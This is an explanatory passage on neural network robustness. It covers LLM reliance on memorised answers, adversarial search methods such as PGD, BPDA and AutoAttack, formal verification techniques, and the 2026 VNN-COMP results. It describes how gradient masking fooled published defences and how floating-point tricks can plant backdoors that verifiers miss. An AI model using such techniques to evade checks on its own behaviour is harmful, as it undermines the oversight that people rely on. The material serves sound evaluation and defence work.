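In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) edited logic problems by changing one logical relation at a time, for example from "to the right of" to "to the left of", and used solver software to check whether the correct answer had changed. They tested seven small open models with 1 to 27 billion weights. When the correct answer had changed, the models still gave the old one in 16% to 42% of problems from FOLIO, a set of logic questions in ordinary English, and in 3% to 24% of problems about putting objects in order.

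A model that reasons badly will sometimes give the old answer by chance, so not all of these unchanged answers reflect excessive invariance. Thatikonda and colleagues therefore treat only rates above 10% as evidence that a model falls back on the original answer. They also made single edits that left the correct answer unchanged, to check whether editing alone confused the models. On FOLIO, Gemma3-27B's accuracy rose by 3.6 points after those edits and fell by 23.3 points after edits that changed the correct answer.

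Riddles make the role of familiarity easier to see. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday; the solution is that his horse is called Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last day to Monday, so that solving it only requires counting days. They edited 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each. The models answered 84.9% of the originals correctly but only 50.7% of the edited versions. For 100 human participants, the figures were 50.5% and 80.5%.

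In about nine in ten of their errors on the edited riddles, the models used a trick where none was needed. Fascendini and colleagues did not count how often a model repeated the exact old answer, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the medical ones. They also ran every model without its extended reasoning mode, which might have prevented some of the errors.

Extended reasoning doesn't always help, though. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports a similar test with classic puzzles edited to make them trivial. Even reasoning models gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) includes a version of the Fibonacci puzzle about breeding rabbits in which the first pair is "permanently infertile". A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the population stays constant. A reasoning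 model rejected that reading as too trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and gave the usual growth as its answer.

Memorisation explains at least part of this. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the opening 40% of every original riddle and asked for the rest word for word. The better a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the edited version. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, every model did better when the trivial puzzle appeared in a new setting with different wording. So the models could often do the reasoning, but the familiar text led them to repeat the old solution.

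A model that keeps its answer when an edit should change it may still be unstable under edits that should leave it the same. On FOLIO, Gemma3-27B kept its old answer in 28% of the problems where the answer should have changed. After a single edit that left the right answer unchanged, its accuracy rose only from 81.2% to 82.1%, but its answers to 16% of the edited problems switched between right and wrong.

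## Searching for a nearby input that changes the prediction

A single counterexample disproves local prediction stability, so the most direct test is to look for one. If a search finds an input inside the ball that the network labels differently, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. If the search finds nothing, either the ball contains no counterexample or the search missed one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry in computer security, where one successful attack is enough to break a defence, but the defence's designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

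### Random sampling

The simplest search draws inputs at random from the ball and runs the network on each. Suppose a share p of the ball has a different label. One random input misses that share with probability 1 − p, so n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If none of n samples changes the label, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the label changes in less than about 3/n of the ball. For 3,000 samples, this limit is 0.1%. The 95% means that if the share were larger than the limit, at least 95% of such tests would find a counterexample.

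The two-input network assigns the label "no" to about 0.56% of the ball of radius 0.6 around (1.02, 1.00). A test with 100 random samples misses every counterexample with probability 0.9944¹⁰⁰, or about 57%. The tester would then conclude that the label changes in less than 3% of the ball, which is true, but the prediction is still unstable. The tester needs about 540 samples for a 95% chance of finding a counterexample.

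The 3/n limit does not depend on the number of features, so sampling is a practical way to estimate probabilistic stability. But the limit never reaches zero, so finding no counterexample does not rule one out. For the earlier network that computes the maximum of ten inputs, it takes roughly 185 billion samples to have a 95% chance of finding a counterexample.

### Following the gradient

A gradient search uses the gradient to move each feature in whichever direction lowers the score. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method does this in one step, moving every feature by the full ε unless its gradient is zero.

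At (1.02, 1.00) the two-input network's ReLU unit is on, the score equals x1 − 0.5, and the gradient is (1, 0). With ε at 0.6, the single step lowers x1 to 0.42 and leaves x2 at 1.00. The score there is 1.00 − 0.5 = 0.50, so the label is still "yes". The gradient was correct at the starting point, but it stopped applying once x1 had fallen by 0.02, to 1.00. Below that value the unit is off and the score depends only on x2, so lowering x1 further doesn't change the score.

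The remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. With steps of 0.1, the search always lowers whichever input is larger at that moment:

| Step | Input | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1.02, 1.00) | 0.52 | yes |
| 1 | (0.92, 1.00) | 0.50 | yes |
| 2 | (0.92, 0.90) | 0.42 | yes |
| 3 | (0.82, 0.90) | 0.40 | yes |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | (0.52, 0.50) | 0.02 | yes |
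| 11 | (0.42, 0.50) | 0 | no |

The eleventh step reaches a counterexample. Rounding on a computer could leave x2 slightly above 0.50, in which case the label would change on the twelfth step instead. That step reaches (0.42, 0.40), where the score is −0.08, the lowest in the ball.

The counterexample is 0.60 from the starting point under L-infinity, so the stability radius cannot be more than 0.60. Repeating the search in smaller balls can bring this limit closer to the true radius, which is 0.52.

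For the network with ten inputs, all at 1.00, the same procedure takes 50 steps, five for each input. Random sampling needed billions of tries.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard form of this search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call it the most popular way to test a network's robustness. For the L-infinity distance and a score that the search wants to lower, each step is

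new x = P(x − η · sign(gradient of the score at x)),

where η (eta) is the step size and P, the projection, moves any point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside it. Under L-infinity this just means resetting each feature to the limit it crossed. With steps of 0.25 in the two-input network, the search goes through (0.77, 1.00), (0.77, 0.75), (0.52, 0.75) and (0.52, 0.50). The fifth step would lower x1 to 0.27, outside the ball, so the projection returns it to 0.42. The label at (0.42, 0.50) is "no".

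With more than two labels, the search needs a single quantity to optimize. Most versions try to increase the cross-entropy loss, the training objective mentioned earlier, which grows as the softmax value of the correct label falls.

The result depends on the step size and the number of steps. With steps of length 0.01 in the two-input network, the search reaches (0.51, 0.51) after 100 steps. The label there is still "yes", but two more steps would change it. Croce and Hein found that adding steps doesn't fix this in real networks, because the loss usually stops improving after a few steps. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

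The two-input network is also unusually easy to search, because following the score downward from any starting point leads to its lowest value in the ball. The score of a large network can have many local minima, and a search may stop at one where the label has not changed. Testers therefore often run PGD several times from random starting points in the ball.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

A gradient search can also fail because the gradient contains no useful information. Suppose someone adds a step to the two-input network that rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. Tiny changes to the inputs now usually have no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never leaves its starting point. Rounding has made the prediction less stable, because any value just below 0.55 now rounds down to 0.5, which reduces the stability radius from 0.52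 to 0.47. But a tester who saw only that PGD had failed might conclude that rounding had made the prediction stable.

Many defences published around 2018 had this kind of flaw. Athalye and colleagues examined nine that had been presented at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. They found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, within the distance limits set in the original papers.

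The gradients failed in different ways, and each failure needed its own remedy. Some defences contained steps, such as rounding, that have no usable gradient. Against these, Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally to get the label, but replaced the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They called this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). In the rounded two-input network, BPDA means ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. The search then reaches (0.52, 0.50) in ten steps, where the label is "no" because both values round to 0.5.

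Other defences changed the input at random before classifying it. This made any single gradient unreliable, so the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. Still others ran a long internal computation that made gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The attack avoided differentiating through that computation by rewriting the problem in different variables.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a gradient search is failing:

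- A single large step finds more counterexamples than many small ones.
- An attack that cannot use the gradient does better than one that can.
- The search fails on some inputs even with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds counterexamples where the gradient search finds none.
- A larger radius does not lead to more counterexamples.

The rounded network shows the fourth sign. PGD finds no label change within 0.6, but about 1,350 of 100,000 random samples would get the label "no". Athalye and colleagues warn that the list of signs may not cover every case, so the absence of these signs doesn't prove that the gradients are sound.

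One defence that held up was adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for counterexamples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Athalye and colleagues reported that a network trained this way had 47% accuracy under attack at an L-infinity radius of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Most of the leading networks in the field now use some form of this method.

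### AutoAttack

The broken defences showed that authors could not reliably test their own work, even when they followed published guidelines. Croce and Hein argued that this was because testers had to adjust each attack by hand for every new defence. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose.

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole ball, and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. The search therefore narrows from the whole ball to the area around the most promising point.

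One version of Auto-PGD raises the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a new loss, because a search using cross-entropy can miss counterexamples when a network's scores are very large. Multiplying the two-input network's score by 1,000 changes no labels, but the score at (1.02, 1.00) becomes 520. The softmax value for "yes" is then below 1 by only about e⁻⁵²⁰, a number with 225 zeros after the decimal point. The gradient of the loss is proportional to that difference, so a computer using 32-bit numbers stores the gradient as zero. Croce and Hein found the same problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry in its gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective until they divided all the scores by a constant.

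Their replacement, the difference of logits ratio, subtracts the highest score among the other labels from the correct label's score, divides the result by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores overall, and reverses the sign. For the photograph with scores of 2.1 for "cat", 1.6 for "dog" and −0.3 for "truck", the ratio is −0.5 / 2.4, or about −0.21. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, so large scores can no longer flatten the gradient in this way. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine incorrect labels in turn.

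The third attack, FAB, looks for the closest counterexample instead of the worst point in a fixed ball. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so misleading gradients do not affect it. It tries up to 5,000 random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to changing its label. An image passes only if all four attacks fail.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 networks it was lower by more than 10%. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it finds every counterexample.

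### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to published networks. Its highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 is 73.71%, at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The network with this score is a WideResNet-94-16, published in 2024 and trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place.

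This network labels 93.68% of the unaltered test images correctly. The attacks therefore found counterexamples for roughly one in five of the images it had labelled correctly. A network trained in the ordinary way, on the same leaderboard, labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

The figure applies only to that dataset, distance and radius. On RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best result at the same radius is 42.66%.

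The 73.71% is also only an upper limit, so RobustBench reports both the AutoAttack result and the lowest figure that any known attack has produced, and ranks networks by the latter:

| CIFAR-10 network | AutoAttack | Best known figure | Attack that lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 73.71% | none |
| The same network with MeanSparse added | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
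| WideResNet-70-16 with a neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% | counterexamples from the network it was built on |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | mainly 30 runs of Square Attack |

MeanSparse adds to a trained network an operation that removes small variations in its hidden features. It appears to improve the best network by 1.57 points when only AutoAttack is used, but an attack that smooths over the added operation finds enough new counterexamples to move the modified network to second place. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the AutoAttack figure and therefore names the MeanSparse network the most robust on this list.

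A search can still give an estimate of robust accuracy that is close to the true value. One small network on the leaderboard was trained to be easy to verify and has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%. AutoAttack's estimate is 32.64%, so the attacks missed counterexamples for at most 0.4% of the test images. But the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and the leaderboard gives no proven lower limit for the top-ranked networks.

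Networks that are more stable at this radius are usually less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared most of the 98 trained defences on the CIFAR-10 list with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and found that the defences' accuracy on unaltered images was on average 7.6 percentage points lower.

Evaluators now treat AutoAttack as a starting point and often add an attack designed for the particular defence, as they did for MeanSparse. Some also check the gradients before they trust a result. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that compares attacks with and without access to the network's internals, using a threshold of 0.15 to flag suspicious discrepancies. Small departures from the standard procedure also affect the figures. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested a quarter of the images and left out FAB, and its results were about half a point higher than the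 leaderboard's.

### The draft ISO standard for statistical testing

In December 2025, ISO (2025) circulated a draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, *Methodology for the use of statistical methods*, a companion to the standard on formal methods. ISO's catalogue lists it as still under development, with voting closed. Serbia's standards institute dates that stage to 28 April 2026.

The draft calls for an organisation to record where it intends to use a system and which input changes the system should withstand. The organisation must also set pass thresholds before the assessment and justify them. During validation, it should test each kind of change separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations. After deployment, it must regularly collect representative data and repeat the assessment against the same thresholds.

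For a known kind of change, such as typing errors, the tester measures the percentage of test cases that fail. For rarer failures, the tester estimates the probability that a change violates the stability requirement. In both cases, the system counts as robust if the result is below a threshold, which is called the critical probability in the second case. With a critical probability of 1% and uniform random noise, the two-input network would pass at a radius of 0.6, even though there are counterexamples within that radius.

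The draft does not set a minimum sample size or confidence level for these tests. If a tester runs ten samples and sees no failures, the measured failure rate is 0%, which is below any threshold, but this result only rules out a true rate above about 26% with 95% confidence. An organisation that wants to be confident the true rate is below the threshold has to choose the sample size itself, for example by setting the 3/n limit equal to the threshold and solving for n.

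Its brief guidance on adversarial testing recommends measuring how often the network misclassifies inputs that have been changed by up to a fixed maximum amount. It gives the fast gradient sign method and PGD as example ways to produce the changes. The fast gradient sign method is the one-step search that misses the counterexample in the two-input network, so whether a network passes can depend on which method is used.

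The draft describes statistical methods as "not sound", meaning that passing a check does not guarantee that a system has the property. The series' earlier overview (ISO, 2021) describes using statistical methods to check whether a system reaches a target threshold, such as an acceptable number of defective units, and formal methods to check whether it always stays within specified bounds.

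## Proving that no nearby input changes the prediction

A failed search leaves open whether the ball contains a counterexample. A verifier is a program that tries to settle the question by reasoning about every input in the ball at once. It returns one of three verdicts:

- Proved: no input in the ball gets a different label.
- Counterexample found: the verifier supplies an input in the ball with a different label.
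- Unknown: the verifier could establish neither of these, or it ran out of time.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every property that is true. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A gradient search that reports "stable" whenever it finds no input that changes the prediction is complete, because a stable ball contains no such input. It is not sound, because it can miss such an input in an unstable ball.

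### Interval bounds

The cheapest way to get a proof is to work out a range for every number in the network, starting from the ranges of the inputs. For a difference such as x1 − x2, the lowest possible value is the lowest x1 minus the highest x2. For a sum, it is the total of the two lowest values. At (1.02, 1.00) the two-input network gives these ranges:

| Quantity | Range for ε = 0.1 | Range for ε = 0.51 |
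|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.92 to 1.12 | 0.51 to 1.53 |
| x2 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.49 to 1.51 |
| x1 − x2 | −0.18 to 0.22 | −1.00 to 1.04 |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0 to 0.22 | 0 to 1.04 |
| Score, computed | 0.40 to 0.82 | −0.01 to 2.05 |
| Score, true | 0.42 to 0.62 | 0.01 to 1.03 |

For ε = 0.1, the computed score never falls below 0.40, so every input in the ball gets "yes". This proves that the prediction is stable. The computed range is wider than the true one, but the proof holds as long as the computed range stays above zero.

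For ε = 0.51 the computed range includes negative scores, so the verdict is "unknown". The true minimum is 0.01, so the prediction is stable. The computed minimum is too low because interval arithmetic treats ReLU(x1 − x2) and x2 as independent and adds their lowest values, 0 and 0.49. But when x2 is 0.49, x1 is at least 0.51, so the ReLU term is at least 0.02.

At this input, interval bounds prove stability for every ε below 0.50, but the stability radius is 0.52. The gap is usually much larger in a deep network because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

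### Splitting the problem into cases

The verifier can remove the error at ε = 0.51 by checking the inputs where the ReLU unit is on separately from those where it is off.

Where x1 is at least x2, the unit is on and the score is x1 − 0.5, which is at least 0.01 because x1 is at least 0.51. Where x2 is at least x1, the unit is off and the score is x2 − 0.5. Here x2 is also at least 0.51, because it is at least x1, so the score is again at least 0.01. The original lower bound on x2, 0.49, would not have been enough. The two cases cover the whole ball, so the prediction is stable.

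This method is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds for the whole ball. If they are inconclusive, it splits the problem, computes bounds for each part, and keeps splitting the parts that remain inconclusive. If a part contains a counterexample, splitting helps to locate it. For ε = 0.55, the lowest score when the unit is on is −0.03, and the verifier can report the input (0.47, 0.45) as a counterexample.

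A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs. For ε = 0.51, plain interval arithmetic succeeds if the verifier cuts the ball into five strips. Four of them divide the values of x2 from 0.49 to 0.51 into steps of 0.005, and the fifth covers everything above 0.51. The lowest computed score is then 0.005. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, but halving the range of every feature in a colour photograph would produce 2 to the power of 150,528 pieces. PyRAT, a French verifier, therefore splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLU units on larger networks, as its developers explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

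### Linear relaxations

Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. Interval arithmetic discards the dependence of ReLU(x1 − x2) on x2, but a linear relaxation keeps part of it by enclosing the unit's output between two straight lines.

Suppose a unit receives a sum t that can lie anywhere from l to u, where l is negative and u is positive. Throughout that range,

αt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l),

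where α (alpha) is any number from 0 to 1. For the lower score bound at ε = 0.51, the verifier replaces ReLU(x1 − x2) with α(x1 − x2), which gives

score ≥ αx1 + (1 − α)x2 − 0.5.

Substituting the smallest values, 0.51 and 0.49, makes the right-hand side 0.02α − 0.01. This equals the interval result of −0.01 when α is 0 and rises to the exact minimum of 0.01 when α is 1, so the verifier can prove stability without splitting. A verifier can search for the best α with gradient steps, as an attack does for the worst input. The α in the name of α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in the 2026 competition, refers to this technique. The β refers to its method for including the conditions from each split, such as "x2 is at least x1", in the bounds.

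The upper line has no adjustable slope, so some cases still need splitting. At (0.40, 0.38), the two-input network predicts "no", and its highest score in the ball for ε = 0.08 is −0.02. The linear relaxation gives an upper limit of 0.05, which is inconclusive because it is above zero. Splitting on whether x1 exceeds x2 gives upper limits of −0.02 and −0.04. Both are negative, so the label is proven to stay "no" throughout the ball.

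*DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows how the error grows in a network with two inputs and two hidden layers. The network uses the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of ReLU. The true range of one output is 0.127 to 0.392, but linear relaxation gives 0.039 to 0.495, an interval 72% wider. The bounds are still tight enough to prove that this output always exceeds the other.

Part of the extra width comes from the ranges used to draw the lines. To enclose a unit in the second hidden layer, the verifier calculates the range of sums the unit can receive from the first layer's overestimates, which makes that range too wide. Lines that are valid over the wider range fit less closely over the true one. DualApp therefore also runs sample inputs or a gradient search to find sums that the unit definitely can receive. It then chooses lines that fit closely over those sums and are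 still valid over the whole overestimated range, so the proof remains sound.

When the relaxed bounds fail to prove stability, either a counterexample exists or the bounds are too loose. Wu and colleagues point out that an algorithm using only relaxations cannot distinguish these cases, so it returns "unknown". That result is not evidence that the prediction is unstable.

### Why exact verification is hard

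Branch and bound can in principle settle any verification question about a ReLU network, but it may have to split the problem into an enormous number of cases. Katz and co-authors proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found an algorithm that is always fast.

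One problem in that class, 3-SAT, shows where the difficulty comes from. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "a or b or not c". If network inputs of 1 and 0 stand for true and false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when that condition fails and 0 when it holds. The network can also detect inputs between 0 and 1 by computing x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x. This value is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

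The score is the total of all these numbers. It is zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and every condition holds. At the centre of the cube, where every input is 0.5, the score is positive and the label is "yes". The L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around the centre is the whole cube, so the prediction is stable within 0.5 exactly when the conditions cannot all be satisfied. A fast verifier for every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Edoardo Manino uses a similar construction to test verifiers in the competition, because it lets him generate problems whose answers he already knows.

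The computation required for a proof depends mainly on how many units are on for some inputs in the ball and off for others. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that it grows exponentially with that number. With 50 such units, there are up to 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) combinations of on and off states. A unit that stays on or stays off throughout the ball adds no combinations. A smaller ε usually leaves fewer of the units that switch, which makes the proof easier.

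The difficulty of a proof also depends on how the network is written. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network to have more undecided units without changing the function it computes. The stability radius stays the same at every input, but a verifier has more cases to consider.

A verifier that checks many inputs can share some of the work between them. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen group inputs with similar activation patterns and verify the balls around them together from an intermediate layer onwards. If the joint proof fails, their system BaVerLy removes the ball most likely to have caused the failure, checks it separately and continues with the rest. On networks for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking each ball alone, and it was still complete. In the best case, the total time fell from 24 hours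 to six.

### Lipschitz certificates

If we know a limit on how fast the score can change, we can prove that the prediction is stable without examining individual units. The certified radius is then the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. At (1.02, 1.00), the radius is 0.52 / 1 = 0.52 under L-infinity.

Finding the constant is the hard part. For a layered network, the usual shortcut is to bound how much each layer can enlarge a change and multiply the bounds together. In the two-input network, written with the hidden units ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2), changing each input by 0.1 can change the first unit by up to 0.2, so the hidden layer has a constant of 2. The output adds the two units, so it can double the change again. The product is 4, and the certified radius falls to 0.52 / 4 = 0.13, a quarter of the true radius.

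The shortcut is so pessimistic here because it assumes that both units change by the maximum amount in the same direction. When x2 falls, the second unit falls too, but the first unit rises or stays the same. The shortcut ignores this cancellation. It is still useful for networks whose designers keep every layer's constant small during training, since it takes little computation and a single constant applies to every input.

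### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and co-authors (2019) developed a method that needs no information about the network's internal structure. It replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the label the original network gives most often. The noise added to each feature follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ.

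Let p_A be the probability that the noisy input gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the next most common. The smoothed classifier's label cannot change within an L2 distance of

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the converted values are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.125 × 4.66, or about 0.58.

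The formula works because moving the input by a small amount moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. This limits how quickly the share of copies with the most common label can fall. In this example, the share is still at least 91% after a move of 0.25 and at least 63% after a move of 0.50. After a move of 0.58, it could fall to 50%, and another label could be equally common.

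The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, and the original network may be less stable. Suppose someone smooths the two-input network with σ = 0.25, allowing the noise to take inputs outside their usual range. The network labels only about 0.04% of the noisy copies of (1.02, 1.00) "no", which gives a certified L2 radius of about 0.83. The original network's L2 radius is only 0.72, since it labels (0.50, 0.50) "no". The smoothed classifier labels that input "yes", because only a quarter of its noisy copies have both values at or below 0.5.

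For a large network nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so the tester estimates it by sampling and uses a lower limit that holds with a stated confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can say with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.993. With σ at 0.25, that certifies a radius of about 0.62. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to about 0.95. Unlike a proof from interval bounds, this guarantee is statistical, with up to a 0.1% chance that the sample gave too high a limit. The deployed system also has to run the network many times for each prediction.

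### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. Most properties concern stability, but some concern other requirements, such as whether a controller keeps a drone in a safe state. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong verdict loses 150 and "unknown" earns nothing. Guessing raises a tool's score on average only if more than about 94% of its guesses are right.

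Thirteen tools took part in 2026, up from seven evaluated in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The networks had between about 100 and 138 million weights. The following table gives the results of some of the tools on that track:

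| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples found | Share solved | Wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 7.5% | 955 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then tries linear relaxations, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods help mainly with proofs. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, a new tool that came second, in two months with Claude Code, a programming assistant.

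The share solved counts both proofs and counterexamples, so 93.8% is not the share of predictions that were stable. The share solved also depends heavily on which instances are included. Nearly a third come from safeNLP, which tests small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights and 30 inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 safeNLP instances and 90.9% of the rest.

safeNLP also illustrates a way of turning changes to text into something a verifier can handle. A language model first converts each sentence and its rewordings into lists of numbers. The property covers the smallest box that contains all of those lists. Such a box can include points that correspond to no sentence at all, so a counterexample in it need not be a text that anyone could write.

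A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, which has 138 million weights, although some of those properties allowed only one pixel to change. It solved 61.5% of the instances for two image transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights each. The transformer benchmark excludes images that a simple method could verify or for which PGD found a counterexample.

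Another benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. One of them labels 57.19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 35.49% are both correct and stable within 8/255. The leading RobustBench network's 73.71% at the same radius is only an upper limit, obtained from attacks. Even for the benchmark's six networks trained for verification, 5% of the 60,000 stability questions remained unanswered after 1,000 seconds each. The competition used 60 questions, chosen to include many of the difficult ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 63.3% of the 60.

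### How the competition checks verdicts

The table's last column combines false verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one such failure. Together they had 1,135, or 180 without Agate, whose total is high largely because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it submitted.

These figures could still include incorrect proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claim of proof unless another tool submits a valid counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT received full points, but the benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools because they removed almost all the instances with known counterexamples. ACT had ten wrong or unsupported verdicts elsewhere in the competition.

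SoundnessBench addresses this problem by including counterexamples designed to be hard to find. SuperSimple's PGD search found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45 in the benchmark's 60 instances. α,β-CROWN's only failure in the main track also came from this benchmark. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a longer-term goal, requiring tools to output a proof that a separate program can check.

The 2026 competition also changed how it checks counterexamples. Earlier editions allowed small violations of the stated limits to accommodate rounding errors. Two contradictory verdicts could then both count as correct, because an input slightly outside the ball might have a different label even if no input inside does. The submitted input must now lie exactly within the limits. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software and check the output without tolerance.

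If a counterexample's output misses the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still receives full points, but the counterexample does not count against a tool that claimed a proof. For example, the two-input network's prediction at (1.02, 1.00) is stable within 0.51995. The input (0.50005, 0.50) is within that distance and has a score of 0.00005, so its label is still "yes". A tool that submitted this input as a counterexample would get full points, and so would a tool that correctly proved stability.

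### Proofs about exact arithmetic and the code in use

Most verifiers prove properties of the network as a mathematical function computed with exact arithmetic. The program that runs the network uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits. Szász and colleagues argue that a sound proof about the function may therefore not hold for the program.

Rounding makes the result depend on precision and on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0 instead of 1. If the program subtracts before adding 1, it gets the right answer. Graphics processors divide long sums among many parallel units, so the order can change from one run to the next.

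Someone could use this to hide a fault. For example, they could add 10 × (s − 1) to the two-input network's score, where s is the result of computing 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right. In exact arithmetic, s is 1, so the extra term is zero and every earlier proof still applies. In 32-bit arithmetic, s is 0, so the score falls by 10 and the network labels every input "no". Szász and colleagues built networks with similar backdoors, triggered by the precision or order of operations in the environment where the network runs. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

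Verifying the network with more digits doesn't solve the problem, because the program in use still rounds. A verifier would have to account for the number format and every order of operations the hardware might use. Szász and colleagues argue that this is computationally much harder. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible alternative, because its rounding error can be bounded.

Their attacks require someone to tamper with the network. Rounding usually changes an ordinary network's scores very slightly, so it matters mainly when a score in the ball is close to the decision boundary. A proof with a minimum score of 0.40 can tolerate much larger rounding errors than one with a minimum of 0.00005. But Szász and colleagues cite experiments by Shanmugavelu and co-workers in which changing the order of operations alone created adversarial inputs.

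### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A certificate applies to only one trained network, and training the same design again can give a very different result. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST, changing only the random seed and stopping each when its accuracy reached 99.4%. They used α,β-CROWN to check the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

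| L-infinity radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across the ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
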